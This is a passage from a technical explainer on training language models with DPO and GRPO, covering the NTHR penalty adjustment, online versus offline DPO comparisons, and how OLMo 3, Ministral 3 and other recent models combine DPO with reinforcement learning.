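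Without the penalty on wrong answers, the correct answers usually gained much more probability. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the task was to count the numbers below 30 that are both odd and prime. A wrong solution followed the right method but left out 29. GRPO penalized the correct steps in that solution as strongly as the omission, which also made the correct solutions less likely to gain probability.

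Removing the penalty altogether isn't a good remedy. A model trained only on its correct answers averaged 39.8% on five math benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on selected tokens, using a score they call the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). For token $k'$ in a wrong answer, the score is

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'} \langle H_{i,k},\, H_{k'} \rangle,$$

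where the sums run over every token of every correct answer. $H$ is the hidden representation from which the model predicts a token, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. This resembles the CHES score, except that CHES sets $\alpha$ to one and gives a single number for a whole pair. Tokens with high NTHR scores were often correct terms, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the counting example.

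In the single-update test, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens consistently helped the correct answers gain probability. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the score identifies tokens that matter to the correct answers.

The evidence that this improves the trained model is weaker. Across five training runs on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. The largest gain, on the 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from the AMC benchmark, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, or five more correct answers out of 40. The model's scores fell on two of the other four benchmarks.

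### What fresh samples change

GRPO normally trains on answers the current policy has just generated, and DPO can too. In online DPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, a reward model or automatic check picks a better and a worse one, and the standard DPO loss compares them.

A calculation shows how fresh answers reduce the noise from tails. Suppose that a choice of words at some point $s$ in the text has no effect on which answer wins. Let $\mu(v \mid s)$ be the probability that whoever wrote the training answers uses token $v$ there. If all pairs have the same weight, as they do at the start of training, DPO's average push on the logit of $v$ is proportional to

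$$\big(P_c(s) - P_r(s)\big)\big(\mu(v \mid s) - \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\big),$$

where $P_c(s)$ and $P_r(s)$ are the shares of chosen and rejected completions that pass through $s$.

In the basil example, "Keep it in" is more common among chosen completions. If another model wrote the answers and followed this phrase with "fresh" 30% of the time, while the policy does so 12% of the time, the second bracket is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. DPO then keeps raising the probability of "fresh", even though the word made no difference to quality. If the policy wrote the answers itself, the bracket is zero. Individual pairs would still raise or lower the probability, but these changes would cancel on average.

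A fixed dataset of the policy's own answers has this property at first but loses it as training changes the policy. Sampling new answers restores it and adds comparisons for text the policy now produces. Kim and colleagues proved that a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while behaving arbitrarily on answers absent from the data, and they recommend online training partly for this reason.

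Fresh sampling does not ensure that two completions diverge at an important decision. Independent samples still diverge wherever their tokens first happen to differ, and the tokens after that point still have no direct counterparts. If the policy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every position and spreads the rest thinly, two samples agree on a token about 81% of the time and share about four tokens on average before diverging. With a probability of 0.99, they share about 49. A more confident policy therefore lengthens the shared prefix without ensuring that the eventual difference matters.

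Fresh samples also don't stop DPO or GRPO from penalizing correct steps in a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues observed that correct answers were suppressed in models learning from their own samples.

### Online DPO compared with GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems with automatically checked answers, and separately on ordinary user requests with answers scored by a reward model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In semi-online DPO, they updated the model that wrote the answers only every few steps, and in online DPO and GRPO, at every step.

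| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on mathematics, where the Math500 scores have standard errors of just over one point. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval, and GRPO did better on ArenaHard. Offline DPO was well behind both on every test. All the DPO runs used answers from the model being trained, so the gap between offline and online DPO comes from how old the answers were. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step.

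DPO and GRPO gave similar results, as the gradient calculation would predict. Pairing every correct answer to a problem with every wrong one brought no substantial improvement over a single random pair. With 1,500 or more steps of fresh samples, averaging over time may have much the same effect as averaging within a group.

Adding a supervised term for the chosen answer didn't help either, because the chosen answers had not lost much probability. By contrast, in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO on a model's own answers suppressed refusals. They did not refresh the answers during training, and most of their pairs contained two refusals, so either difference could explain why the results differ.

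Some online training runs became unstable, and online training sharply narrowed the policy's next-token distributions on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, so the near tie may not hold for larger models or much longer reasoning.

### DPO before reinforcement learning in OLMo 3

Developers often use DPO and reinforcement learning together. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, measured what each stage adds. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a GRPO-based method that scored answers with automatic checks and a judge model. The table shows the average score on ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

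| Training after fine-tuning | Average | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better on average than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and the combination did best. The scores come from a single evaluation run, and the two methods used different data, so the table is better evidence for the value of combining them than for which is better.

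The preference pairs test how much DPO can learn from divergent completions. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a far weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The pairs were therefore off-policy, and because both models wrote long reasoning before answering, the completions presumably diverged almost at once. In a development run, DPO on these pairs raised the ten-benchmark average from 70.3 to 72.9 and the AIME 2025 score from 58.8 to 66.3. Further supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, so the gain came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

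These results count against a strong reading of the phi-4 argument, that such comparisons teach a model little about reasoning. They also differ from the results for phi-4's own full-length pairs, which barely improved its MATH score, and for Huang and Goyal's dataset, where always choosing the stronger model's answer did harm. One likely reason is the large quality gap between the two Qwen models, which averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on the same benchmarks. The chosen answers probably had sounder reasoning than the rejected ones much more consistently than in the other two datasets. The OLMo team didn't test pairs that branch at an important step, which might have taught the model more.

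### How developers use DPO now

Recent reports describe open models that use DPO at different points in training. The instruction-following version of OLMo 3 had a DPO stage that used a dataset called Dolci Instruct DPO. The dataset combines preference pairs from a strong and a weak model with pairs labeled by a judge model, and using both kinds improved results more than using either alone.

Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO as the last training stage for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning in the instruction-following versions and after GRPO in the reasoning versions. The policy writes two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses that probability instead of a fixed winner, so it is lowest at a finite margin, as in IPO. If one answer has a 90% probability of being better, that margin is $\log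 9$, or about 2.2. An answer that repeats itself endlessly is automatically treated as the worse one. Mistral reports that online DPO was significantly better than the offline version at matching human preferences, but gives no figures.

*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) also places DPO after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model had only online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed dataset before online DPO. *Limite 1B*, from November, instead describes a short DPO run before reinforcement learning.

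*Thomson* (2026) replaces a separate supervised stage with two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, because plain fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities. The first round covers a broad mixture of tasks, and the second trains the model for long research tasks. When the model has to learn a particular format, the DPO objective includes a supervised component.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes the published recipes for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as alternating supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage.

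One reason to keep DPO in the training sequence is that it can require less computation than reinforcement learning. When the OLMo team trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, generating the answers took about 14 times as much computation as learning from them. Offline DPO doesn't generate answers during training, and its pairs can be reused. Online DPO does, but it needs only two per prompt, and Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online results suggest that the model generating them can be a somewhat older version of the policy.
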